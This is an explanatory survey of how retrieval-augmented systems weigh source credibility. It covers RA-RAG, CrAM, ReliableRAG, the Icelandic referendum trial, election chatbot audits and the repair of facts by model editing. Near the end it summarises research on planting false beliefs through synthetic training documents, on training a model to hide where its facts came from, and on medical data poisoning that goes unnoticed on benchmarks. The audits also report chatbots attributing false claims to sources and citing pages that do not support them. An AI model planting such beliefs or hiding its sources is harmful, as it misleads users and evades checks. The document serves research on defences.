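When a user asks a question, the system queries sources from most to least reliable until four have answered, then takes a weighted vote. In one example, six sources were asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 and the rest gave no answer. An unweighted vote picks 2018. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which give weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89, which gives a weight of 4.34, so the weighted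 vote correctly picks 2017.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions with nine simulated sources. Reliable sources were accurate 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%. Llama 3 8B generated the answers.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal vote | RA-RAG | Vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
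| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Agreement can identify two honest sources among seven dishonest ones because of how the researchers built the sources. Whenever a source had to give false information, it picked one of nine wrong answers at random, independently of the others. Two sources that were both wrong would therefore agree only about one time in nine, while sources that gave the correct answer always agreed.

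Websites that copy from each other don't behave like that. If three of five sites repeat the same outdated guide and the other two follow the current law, the outdated answer wins three votes to two when all sites have equal weight. When the check questions all concern rules that have changed, the three copying sites get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 4, while the two correct sites get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Every further round produces the same error. The simulations don't test this case. *CrEst* (2025), which scores the passages retrieved for a question by how closely they agree with each other, presumably has the same weakness.

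Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on two politicians and a social media account that shares breaking news. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, searched Google News and had GPT-4o-mini answer from the results. The estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 based on fact-checkers' verdicts or the team's own checks. This is encouraging because the falsehoods were real, not made up for the test. But fact-checks of many of the politicians' claims had already been published, and some probably appeared in the search results. The method was less accurate for the breaking-news account, where less coverage existed, and Hwang and colleagues expect difficulty with specialised subjects for the same reason. They also note that if a reliable account suddenly starts spreading falsehoods, for example after someone hacks it, its estimate would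 not change until the next update.

With 1,000 sources, querying every source separately meant processing an average of about 627,000 tokens per question. Stopping after four relevant sources cut that to 5,400 and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

### Telling the model what to trust

A system that has a credibility score for each document can use the scores in several ways. The simplest is to state them in the prompt, much as the Icelandic service recommended a list of trusted domains. Another is to delete documents with low scores. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) instead trains the model to take credibility labels into account, a method called credibility-aware generation.

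Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, avoid training and adjust the model's attention while it answers. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it influences the next step. CrAM multiplies the weights on a document's tokens by

(document's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

and then scales the weights so that they again add up to one. It does this only in the heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions with a false document attached, suppressed that document in one head at a time, and measured how far the probability of the false answer fell. Adjusting every head worked much less well for Llama 3 8B, whose TriviaQA score dropped from 64.4% to 51.5%.

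The table shows that model's TriviaQA results when it was given four genuine Wikipedia passages and one false document. For one column, the researchers supplied the correct labels, and for the other, GPT-3.5 scored the documents.

| Input | Correct labels | GPT-3.5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four genuine passages and one false document, no scores | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| The same, with scores in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
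| The same, after deleting low-scoring documents | not tested | 57.7% |
| The same, with CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

The model scored 55.7% without any documents, so the harm from one false document outweighed the benefit of the four genuine ones. With only the genuine documents, it scored 64.3%, so CrAM, given correct labels, did as well on this test as deleting the false document would have. CrAM has an advantage over deletion when the credibility scores contain errors, because reducing a document's influence loses less information than removing it. Across three models and two sets of questions, CrAM beat deletion by 1.4 to 4.5 points using credibility scores from GPT-3.5. This gain is useful but far smaller than the improvement of more than 20 points that the paper reports over ordinary retrieval.

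Writing the scores into the prompt was less dependable. It helped Llama 3 8B substantially, but even with correct labels it lowered the older Llama 2 13B's TriviaQA score from 28.0% to 23.1%.

CrAM's formula always gives the lowest-scoring document a multiplier of zero, however good it is. If three documents had scores of 8, 9 and 10 out of 10, the selected heads would ignore the first completely. These tests could not reveal this weakness, because the lowest-scoring document was always false when the labels were correct.

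### Scoring single claims

All of these methods judge a document or a source as a whole, yet a trustworthy page can contain a mistake and a poor page can contain a fact. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score individual claims instead. A language model first breaks every document into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Another step asks a model whether the subject and object exist and whether the stated relation between them is real, and has it rate the claim from 0 to 10. When a question arrives, the system ranks the claims by

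0.4 × similarity + 0.6 × credibility

which is the additive formula from the worked example, with a w of 0.6. Jiang and colleagues chose that balance because it worked best on a separate set of questions. A model then builds several chains of claims, adding one at a time until a chain contains enough to answer.

The method is for questions that need facts from more than one document. In one example, the system had to connect a handshake deal with Walt Disney over the Oregon Duck mascot to the year Disney created the character. In a false document, the deal was over Mickey Mouse. The system ranked that claim low, kept the genuine one and answered "Donald Duck".

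The table shows the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the reference on three sets of such questions, with one false document added to each question.

| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Deleting documents that a model scored low | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| ReliableRAG without its scoring step | 37.8% | 30.1% | 17.2% |
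| ReliableRAG with a model's credibility scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG with correct credibility labels | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

The last row, the paper's headline result, relies on correct labels, which no real system has. With a model's own scores, most of the advantage over ordinary RAG came from breaking the documents into claims and assembling them in order. The scoring step added about two points on two of the tests and nothing on the third. It added eight or nine points in a second version that passes the original documents to the answering model, but with a model's scores that version did worse overall.

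Not knowing which claims are true accounts for the gap of 10 to 16 points between the last two rows. Like the reranker for CompactDS, a model that rates claims without looking anything up can only compare them with its memory. Hwang and colleagues object to similar scores for documents because people add retrieval when a model's memory is inadequate, which makes that memory a poor basis for judging what retrieval returns. Scoring individual claims can catch an error in a good source, but only if the model's memory already contains the correct information.

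### Artificial falsehoods and real mistakes

Language models wrote most of the false documents in these tests: GPT-3.5 for CrAM, GPT-4o-mini for RA-RAG and GLM-4-Flash for ReliableRAG. CrAM's false documents were news-style articles and its genuine ones were Wikipedia passages, so GPT-3.5 may have scored some documents by style instead of accuracy. Some of its false documents also revealed the right answer by denying it, as in a statement that the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics "was not Roentgen, but Einstein". Deng and colleagues think this explains why CrAM sometimes scored higher with a false document present than ordinary RAG did without one.

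Real errors often appear in otherwise reliable sources. A guide from 2025 was accurate when written but is now out of date. The European Parliament's timeline, which any sensible system would rate highly, appears to get the adoption date wrong. Neither of the ranking formulas above accounts for a document's age, and RA-RAG gives a source the same weight on every subject and for every year. A builder could easily add the publication date, but a newer page isn't always better, so someone would need to test how much weight the date deserves.

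False documents are also much more common in the tests than they would be in most collections, as Wu and colleagues point out about their own test. A credibility score is less useful when false documents are rare, because a larger share of the documents it rejects are genuine. Suppose a scorer rejects 90% of false documents and 10% of genuine ones. If one document in five is false, as in CrAM's main test, about 31% of the rejected documents are genuine. That share rises to about 84% if only one document in 50 is false.

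## Do vetted sources beat open web search in practice?

If people vet a collection in advance, the model doesn't have to judge each document when a question arrives. But people can check only so many documents, so a vetted collection covers less than the web, which has something on almost every subject. Trials of working systems give an idea of how much vetting reduces coverage and improves reliability.

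### The Icelandic trial

Iceland scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the EU. In the months before it, Einarsson and colleagues tested two versions of the public service's question-answering system, one limited to the archive of vetted articles and the other able to search the web. They identified the main themes of the public debate, had a Gemini model write 287 questions about them, and put every question to both versions. Five reviewers produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers, using seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagging any cited source they considered unfit.

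| Share of evaluations | Vetted archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, where the question was answered | 89% | 85% |
| Relevant sources, where the question was answered | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits, where the question was answered | 87% | 72% |

The archive version failed to answer about half the time, usually replying that the archive did not have enough information. Reviewers often marked those replies down on other criteria too, which explains most of the web's lead in the second row. When reviewers judged that the question had been answered, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. In those cases, the archive version did better on sources and its answers were more often ready to publish, though the archive may have covered the easier questions.

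At these rates, 100 evaluations would include about 78 accurate answers and 14 inaccurate ones from the web, compared with 43 and 5 from the archive. If a refusal neither helps nor harms, the archive is better only when an inaccurate answer does at least four times as much harm as an accurate one does good. That may be true for questions about drug doses, but it is harder to argue for most questions about EU policy.

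Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined, or 35%. Of their 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The answers contained 1,088 citations, so reviewers did not flag about nine in ten. The most common objections were to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports of something the answer could have cited directly.

These objections mostly concerned who had published a page, so a flagged page could still be accurate. Reviewers judged 84% of the web answers with a flagged source to be free of hallucinations, compared with 92% of the other web answers, and this difference could also be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that open web search cites sources an editor would reject, but weak evidence that those sources made the answers false.

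The trial also can't show how much more trustworthy the archive was. Because editors had already approved the archive articles, reviewers could flag them only as outdated, whereas they could flag web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged a source in 6% of the archive answers, but that figure measures a different problem from the web's 35%.

The reviewers were five social science students with a background in European affairs, and they could see which version had produced each answer. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six of those. The archive's articles dated from 2011 to 2013, while the questions came from the debate of 2026, so an up-to-date archive would presumably have answered many more.

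How far a fixed collection falls behind web search probably depends on the questions. CompactDS performed comparably to Google on exam questions, which rarely depend on recent events. But *Search From the Start* (2026) found that live web search led to more accurate answers than searching Wikipedia or Sphere, a large fixed collection of web pages. The live web search also used a different search engine, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

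A service can use both kinds of source. Of the 179 Icelandic questions that reviewers judged in both versions, the web version answered 82 that the archive version did not, and the archive version answered 8 that the web version did not. Reviewers also noticed that some web answers missed a better article in the service's own archive. Einarsson and colleagues had deliberately left the service's site off the list of recommended sources, and they suggest adding it before the public uses the system.

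### Recommending trusted sites or enforcing a list

The Icelandic web version had instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites. Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions again with and without the list to measure its effect. Listed sites received 21% of the citations with the list and 12% without it, so about four in five citations went to other sites even with the list. An unlisted site isn't necessarily a bad one, but the instruction did little to control the search.

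Seemingly minor technical details may have mattered more. In the main trial, the web version never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In the rerun, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The rerun used the same model and search tool, but the researchers asked for citations in a structured format and ran it a few days apart from the main trial. An audit of one configuration may therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both use the same model.

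A builder can also restrict the search tool to approved sites, a method called whitelisting. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, with 130 neurology questions and three versions of Sonar, Perplexity's web-searching model. Each version answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

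| System | Correct with the open web | Correct with the two approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

Whitelisting improved all three systems. It cut basic Sonar's share of plainly wrong answers by about a third. That share hardly changed for the two stronger versions, which improved mainly on answers that had been incomplete or slightly inaccurate. The stronger versions also seemed less affected by poor sources. When basic Sonar cited at least one non-professional page, such as a blog or news site, the odds of a higher grade were half as high. Source type made no significant difference for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro.

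The test was unusually favourable to whitelisting because the researchers had written the questions from the Academy's own guidelines, so the approved sites were almost certain to contain the answers. Developers can seldom know in advance where every answer will be. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but argue that most of the gain comes from using authoritative sources in general rather than these two sites. They point to OpenEvidence, a medical system that searches only biomedical literature and answered 82% of the questions correctly.

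That result arguably supports the opposite conclusion. OpenEvidence did about as well as the two stronger versions of Sonar did with the open web, so a broad collection of professional literature showed no clear advantage. The comparison is uncertain because OpenEvidence's underlying model is undisclosed. Sonar and Sonar-Pro did share an underlying model, but Sonar-Pro could take in more sources at once. Switching from Sonar to Sonar-Pro on the open web raised accuracy by 19 points, slightly more than whitelisting did for Sonar. A system may therefore gain as much from taking in more web sources as from being limited to vetted ones.

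### Why professional collections still produce false answers

Legal publishers have large professional collections and have sold AI research tools with promises such as "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of such tools, covering products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, but far more often than advertised. Current versions may do better, but even a database that contains only genuine judgments can return one that a later court overruled or that applies in another jurisdiction.

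*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) shows how a search can fail. The study used 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of US medical licensing exams. A conventional retrieval system found 16 passages for each question in a mixed medical collection. Eighteen medical experts then checked which passages contained information that a good answer needed, which ones the models cited, and whether the answers were true and complete.

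Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were factual fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. The models also cited irrelevant passages and failed to use helpful ones. When the search missed the evidence for an essential fact, Llama 3.1 8B included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered without retrieval. Retrieval seems to have led the model to leave out facts it would otherwise have included.

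Kim and colleagues then kept retrieval but improved the search. They rewrote the queries to cover more of what an answer needed and trained a filter on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages. All nine models they tested had higher average accuracy with these changes than with conventional retrieval. The gain came from finding relevant passages, since the filter did not select for trustworthiness.

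Trustworthy sources can also disagree for good reason. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* tests whether models follow medical guidelines from the United States and elsewhere. With web search, DeepSeek followed the US guidelines in 24 of 30 cases and the others in 15 of 30. OpenAI's o3 followed the US guidelines in 27 cases and the others in 24. A respectable US guideline may be the wrong source for a hospital in another country, and a single reliability score for each publisher would not show this.

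### How much do stronger models gain?

The fairest way to measure what sources add is to run the same model with and without them. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models this way on 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer. With retrieval, each model received five passages from the guideline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 graded the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with reference answers.

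| Model | Change in accuracy with the guideline | Answers with a hallucination, without the guideline | Answers with a hallucination, with the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | 28% | 4% |

The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were too small to distinguish reliably from chance, partly because both already scored near the top of the scale. Hallucinations fell sharply for every model, from 42% to 4% on average. Answers became much shorter with the guideline, which leaves less room for mistakes, but the drop in hallucinations remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

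The size of that reduction depends on whether human reviewers or an automated judge count the hallucinations. In an earlier round, human reviewers found hallucinations in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, and in 7.3% of the answers from a GPT-5 assistant that had it. Vollmer and colleagues prefer the automated judge because, 98.5% of the time, the reviewers could tell which answers had used the guideline, even after the team removed the citations. But the judge's reference answers came from the same guideline, so a model with access to it had an advantage that it would not have on questions drawn from other sources.

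Other medical results suggest that strong models gain less. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the two best-performing models did no better with even the improved search than when answering from memory. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) describes a system that retrieves eye-care guidelines. The system scored 0.627 for accuracy, compared with 0.634 for GPT-5.4, and was worse at following instructions.

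Retrieval can still make answers easier to check. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026), a system built on clinical guidelines had an unsupported-claim rate of 28.8%, compared with 72.1% without retrieval. Its rate of conflict with required knowledge fell from 16.3% to 2.7%. A link to the relevant passage helps a doctor check a recommendation, even when the model would have given the same advice without retrieval.

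None of these paired tests used the strongest models of late 2026. Those models can answer more questions correctly from memory, but even the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience failed on about a third of the questions. A source could help with those questions if the search finds one and the model reads it correctly.

### What do audits of news answers show?

Most people use general assistants that search the open web, and several organisations have audited their answers. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The study followed an earlier one by the BBC.

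The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI-generated answers they evaluated. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant.

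"Sourcing" here includes whether the assistant reports a source accurately, as well as which source it chooses. One of the broadcasters' main concerns was that assistants attributed false claims to them. A whitelist of public broadcasters would not prevent this, because the error is in what the assistant says the source reported, and the source itself may be excellent.

The audits show no clear trend. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 51% of answers in the BBC's study of February 2025 had significant problems, compared with 37% in the later study. But The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, the share of chatbot responses containing false claims rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025. NewsGuard's tests focus on false claims already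 in circulation, so they probably measure resistance to misinformation more than accuracy on ordinary news.

### Testing chatbots before the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several more tests. Questions about voting are useful for testing because researchers can check the answers against official sources.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, in late 2025 and early 2026. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models with web search switched on about voting in ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) gives the results for October from a larger project commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers on that project collected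 more than 150,000 answers from seven services.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (*Washington Post*), Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses across the country. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a broader test by the company Forum AI on elections and other news topics.

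| Test | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A factual error that researchers could verify | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Inaccurate or outdated voting information | 12% |
| Gardner | A wrong or outdated fact about how to vote | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | The wrong congressional district, in guides that named one | 22% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

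The rates differ so much mainly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Working out a district from a street address is harder than giving the date of a primary. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their figure is probably higher than the national average. They found that another 16% of answers were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline.

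The 0% result needs some qualification. During the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, which contain almost no claims that could be false. ChatGPT kept writing answers, and its error rate fell from 8.2% to zero, but the second round covered only three states. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time.

Gardner's results varied more by service than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises coverage by the US public broadcaster NPR.

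The six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested also did worse in Spanish, with 55% of answers accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. The election rules are the same in either language, so the gap may come from a shortage of Spanish-language sources, the models' weaker reading and writing in Spanish, or both. In Gardner's results, only 15% of the official pages cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

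### Bad sources and misread ones

Tracing errors to their sources can show whether better sources would have helped, which an error rate alone can't. Schaul and Duncan traced errors in some of the voter guides and often found that they came from poor websites, many apparently written with AI. For example, ChatGPT placed an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, citing myvotega.com, which contained the same mistake. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had used it. Retrieving the state's own records would have prevented this error if ChatGPT had read them correctly.

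Other errors look more like misreading. In a guide for an address in Wyoming, Claude listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. A bad website could have mixed up the offices, but it is at least as likely that the model combined accurate information incorrectly. A vetted list of candidates contains the same names and offices, so a model could make the same mistake with it.

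Some answers were out of date. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave outdated information in 20% of its English answers to de la Fuente and colleagues, including dates from the 2024 election. Google's AI Mode told a Maryland voter that Representative Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. Such errors could come from an old page or from what the model learned in training, and the two causes need different fixes.

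An answer may cite a page that doesn't support it. States United describes a test commissioned by the *New York Times* in which 37% to 56% of Google's AI Overviews, depending on the model, made claims that their cited sources did not support. Some of those claims may have been true, but readers could not have confirmed them by following the links.

Differences between models also suggest that the choice of source only partly determines how reliable answers are. With web search on, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers to de la Fuente and colleagues' English questions were accurate and complete, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 61% to 66% for the other four models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did almost equally well even though they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. Meta's Muse Spark often cited social media, but its answers were wrong about as often with those citations as without them.

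This evidence is weaker than it may seem. De la Fuente and colleagues classified websites partly by whether their addresses ended in .gov, .com or .org, which is a weak guide to whether a particular page was right. They also asked each question only once. But most citations in answers to ordinary voting questions were to government sites, and models still made mistakes. For example, two of Muse Spark's answers gave the date of Election Day as 4 November, when it was 3 November.

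OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to supply better election sources through partnerships, including one each with the nonprofit Democracy Works. Anthropic says its agreement brings official, state-specific voting information into conversations on Claude's website. Schaul and Duncan found that the companies' efforts had not prevented significant errors. They don't show whether the chatbots failed to consult the vetted information or misinterpreted it, so it is unclear whether the companies need better coverage, more reliable search or a model that interprets sources more accurately.

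## Are bad sources easier to fix at retrieval or in training?

Every collection of sources contains mistakes, so it matters how easily somebody can correct them. This is easier at retrieval, because an operator can open a datastore and change a document, while nobody can find the sentence with the AI Act's start date in a model's weights.

### The case for retrieval

Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, argued that models with retrieval should replace models that rely on their weights alone. Four of their points concern repair and upkeep:

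- An operator can remove a document from a datastore. To undo the effect of a training document, a developer would first have to trace it in an enormous corpus.
- A reader can check an answer against the passages that the system retrieved. The Stanford AI Lab had earlier called this "a transparent contract with users".
- An operator can add new facts without training the model again.
- The model and the datastore are separate parts, so a builder can replace either one, and a single collection can serve many models.

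Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's experiments, and much of the evidence on repairing models is newer.

### Correcting a fact in the weights

The surest way to remove a document's influence is to delete every copy from the training corpus and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about a hundred billion times as much computation as re-indexing one corrected page of a thousand tokens. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change a model after it has been trained.

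Knowledge editing alters a small part of the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe the most common approach. Software finds the token that most strongly determines the answer, usually the last one in the subject's name, and the layer where changing that token's numbers has the most effect. It then looks for a change Δ to the layer's weights W that minimises

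‖(W + Δ)k − m‖

where k is the list of numbers that represents the token before the layer, and m is the list that would lead to the new answer. A second term penalises changes to the answers for a sample of unrelated facts.

Published success rates for model editing averaged about 96%, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that most of this came from lenient tests. The usual tests fed the model the correct words as it went along and cut its answer off at the length of the reference answer. One edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The reference answer was "April 1st", so the usual test would have cut off the rest and counted the answer as correct.

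Yang and colleagues instead let the models finish their answers. They took questions that each model had got wrong, edited the right answers into the model and asked again. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B with one edit at a time and after 1,000 edits in a row.

| Editing method | Correct after a single edit | Correct after 1,000 edits | Unrelated knowledge preserved after 1,000 edits |
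|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, kept most of its corrections but damaged nearly everything else. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate module, did no damage but corrected almost nothing. In a smaller test with MEMIT, later edits undid earlier ones. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports similar deterioration for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method.

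Recent editing methods hold up over many more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B did about as well on six general language tasks after 20,000 edits as before them, which answers the complaint about side effects, at least for those tasks. But the edits came from ZsRE, a standard benchmark on which Yang and colleagues saw average success fall from 96% to 44% when they replaced the usual test with a realistic one. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) reports a negligible loss of accuracy with up to 5,000 edits. Its method is similar to retrieval because it selects the edits relevant to each question and then steers the model's output.

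Even a successful edit may be superficial. After Liu and colleagues edited models to give the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux as English instead of French, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods they tested failed in this way on all four sets of facts. Completing a sentence that ends in "not" is an odd task, but the methods also did much worse on true-or-false questions about the new fact. A company might well ask whether the AI Act's high-risk rules are already in force, and an edit that only links the Act's name to a date might not change the model's answer.

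Training on many documents changes a model more thoroughly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated one false claim as true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. The model then applied the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually kept to it through four rounds of argument with another model. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well, and the model-editing method AlphaEdit did poorly throughout.

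The same method would presumably work for true corrections, but it is a lot of work for one fact. Without precautions, the model also brought up the new claim in answers to unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that small models trained this way became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Training on a true fact might do less harm, but they did not test that.

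Unlearning, by contrast, aims to make a model stop producing information without replacing it. The information often comes back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a little further training on harmless text restored it. Text about other people in the same format brought the information back, but text about the same people in a different format did not. A company that removed a falsehood and later fine-tuned the model on its own customer letters could therefore restore the falsehood by accident. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered some unlearned information without further training, by changing only the prompt.

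One explanation, from *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that current methods suppress the output but leave the knowledge in place. The strength of this suppression seems to vary. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks took longer to relearn some rules of an artificial grammar when the fine-tuning that removed those rules had lasted longer. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that resists relearning better than standard methods, though not as well as retraining without the data.

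### Removing a document from a datastore

Deleting a document from a datastore has none of these side effects, but it may not remove the error, because other documents may repeat it. Suppose 30 pages give the AI Act's old start date, and an editor has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that the editor misses at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Reworded copies are the hardest to find, and a search that used to return the deleted page will now return the next closest match, which may be one of these copies. The operator may also have to correct stored summaries, search results and ready-made answers to common questions.

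The model's memory is another obstacle. If an operator deletes the outdated guide without replacing it, the model may still give the old date from its weights, so replacing a bad document is safer than deleting it. Even then, the model may not use the replacement. In *ClashEval*, when a correct passage contradicted a model's wrong memory, the 2024 models adopted the passage's answer in 79% to 90% of cases.

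A model may also abandon a correction in its input when a user challenges it. Slocum and colleagues compared training a model on a false claim with stating the claim in a carefully written prompt. The prompted model used the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. This was the right response because the claims were false, but a model with an outdated memory might abandon a true correction in the same way if a user argued for the old date.

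Asai and colleagues mention a stricter arrangement, in which a developer keeps certain text out of training and puts it only in the datastore. Deleting it there removes it from the system, because the model never learned it. They cite work in which models still performed well on subjects they had not trained on but could search. Few developers could do this for facts that appear all over the web.

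The argument that bad sources are easy to fix at retrieval is also much stronger for a curated corpus than for open web search, where an operator can only block a page or ask its publisher to correct it. But a curated corpus stays correct only if somebody maintains it. The Icelandic archive had public funding from 2011 to 2013, and then nobody updated it for more than a decade.

### Tracing, updating and sharing

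Sutradhar and Roger's experiments support the claim that errors are easier to trace at retrieval. They put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Models trained on a false fact instead presented it as their own knowledge, leaving readers no source to check. But Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model to use facts from its prompt without mentioning where they came from, so a model is not guaranteed to name the prompt.

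A link to a source helps only people who follow it. In the Icelandic trial, Einarsson and colleagues compared web answers that cited a flagged source with those that did not. Reviewers judged 73% of the answers with a flagged source well written, compared with 83% of the others, and 90% appropriate in scope, compared with 95%. Both differences could be due to chance. But they considered only 47% of the answers with a flagged source ready to publish after minor edits, compared with 81% of the others. Reviewers who inspected the sources noticed a problem they could hardly have seen from the prose alone.

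Bad sources are faster to fix at retrieval. A new document is available as soon as the software has indexed it, although the search still has to rank it above older pages. Training is also less certain to work. After Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on claims about events after its original training data ended, it still declined to answer about 20% of open-ended questions about them because the events were too recent, down from 50% before.

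Models can easily share a collection when the system adds passages to the model's input. MassiveDS, for example, worked with three families of models without special training. Sharing is harder with designs like RETRO, which feeds retrieved text into the model's inner layers and so requires changes to the model and further pretraining. The index also stores numbers produced by an embedding model, so a builder who changes that model has to index everything again. Both corrections and errors in a shared collection reach every model that uses it.

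### Deliberate corruption

Some errors are deliberate. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training corpus with medical misinformation. Models trained on it were more likely to repeat medical errors, but the effect was hard to notice because they matched uncorrupted models on the benchmarks researchers routinely use for medical AI. The increase in harmful answers was modest, at 4.8% according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

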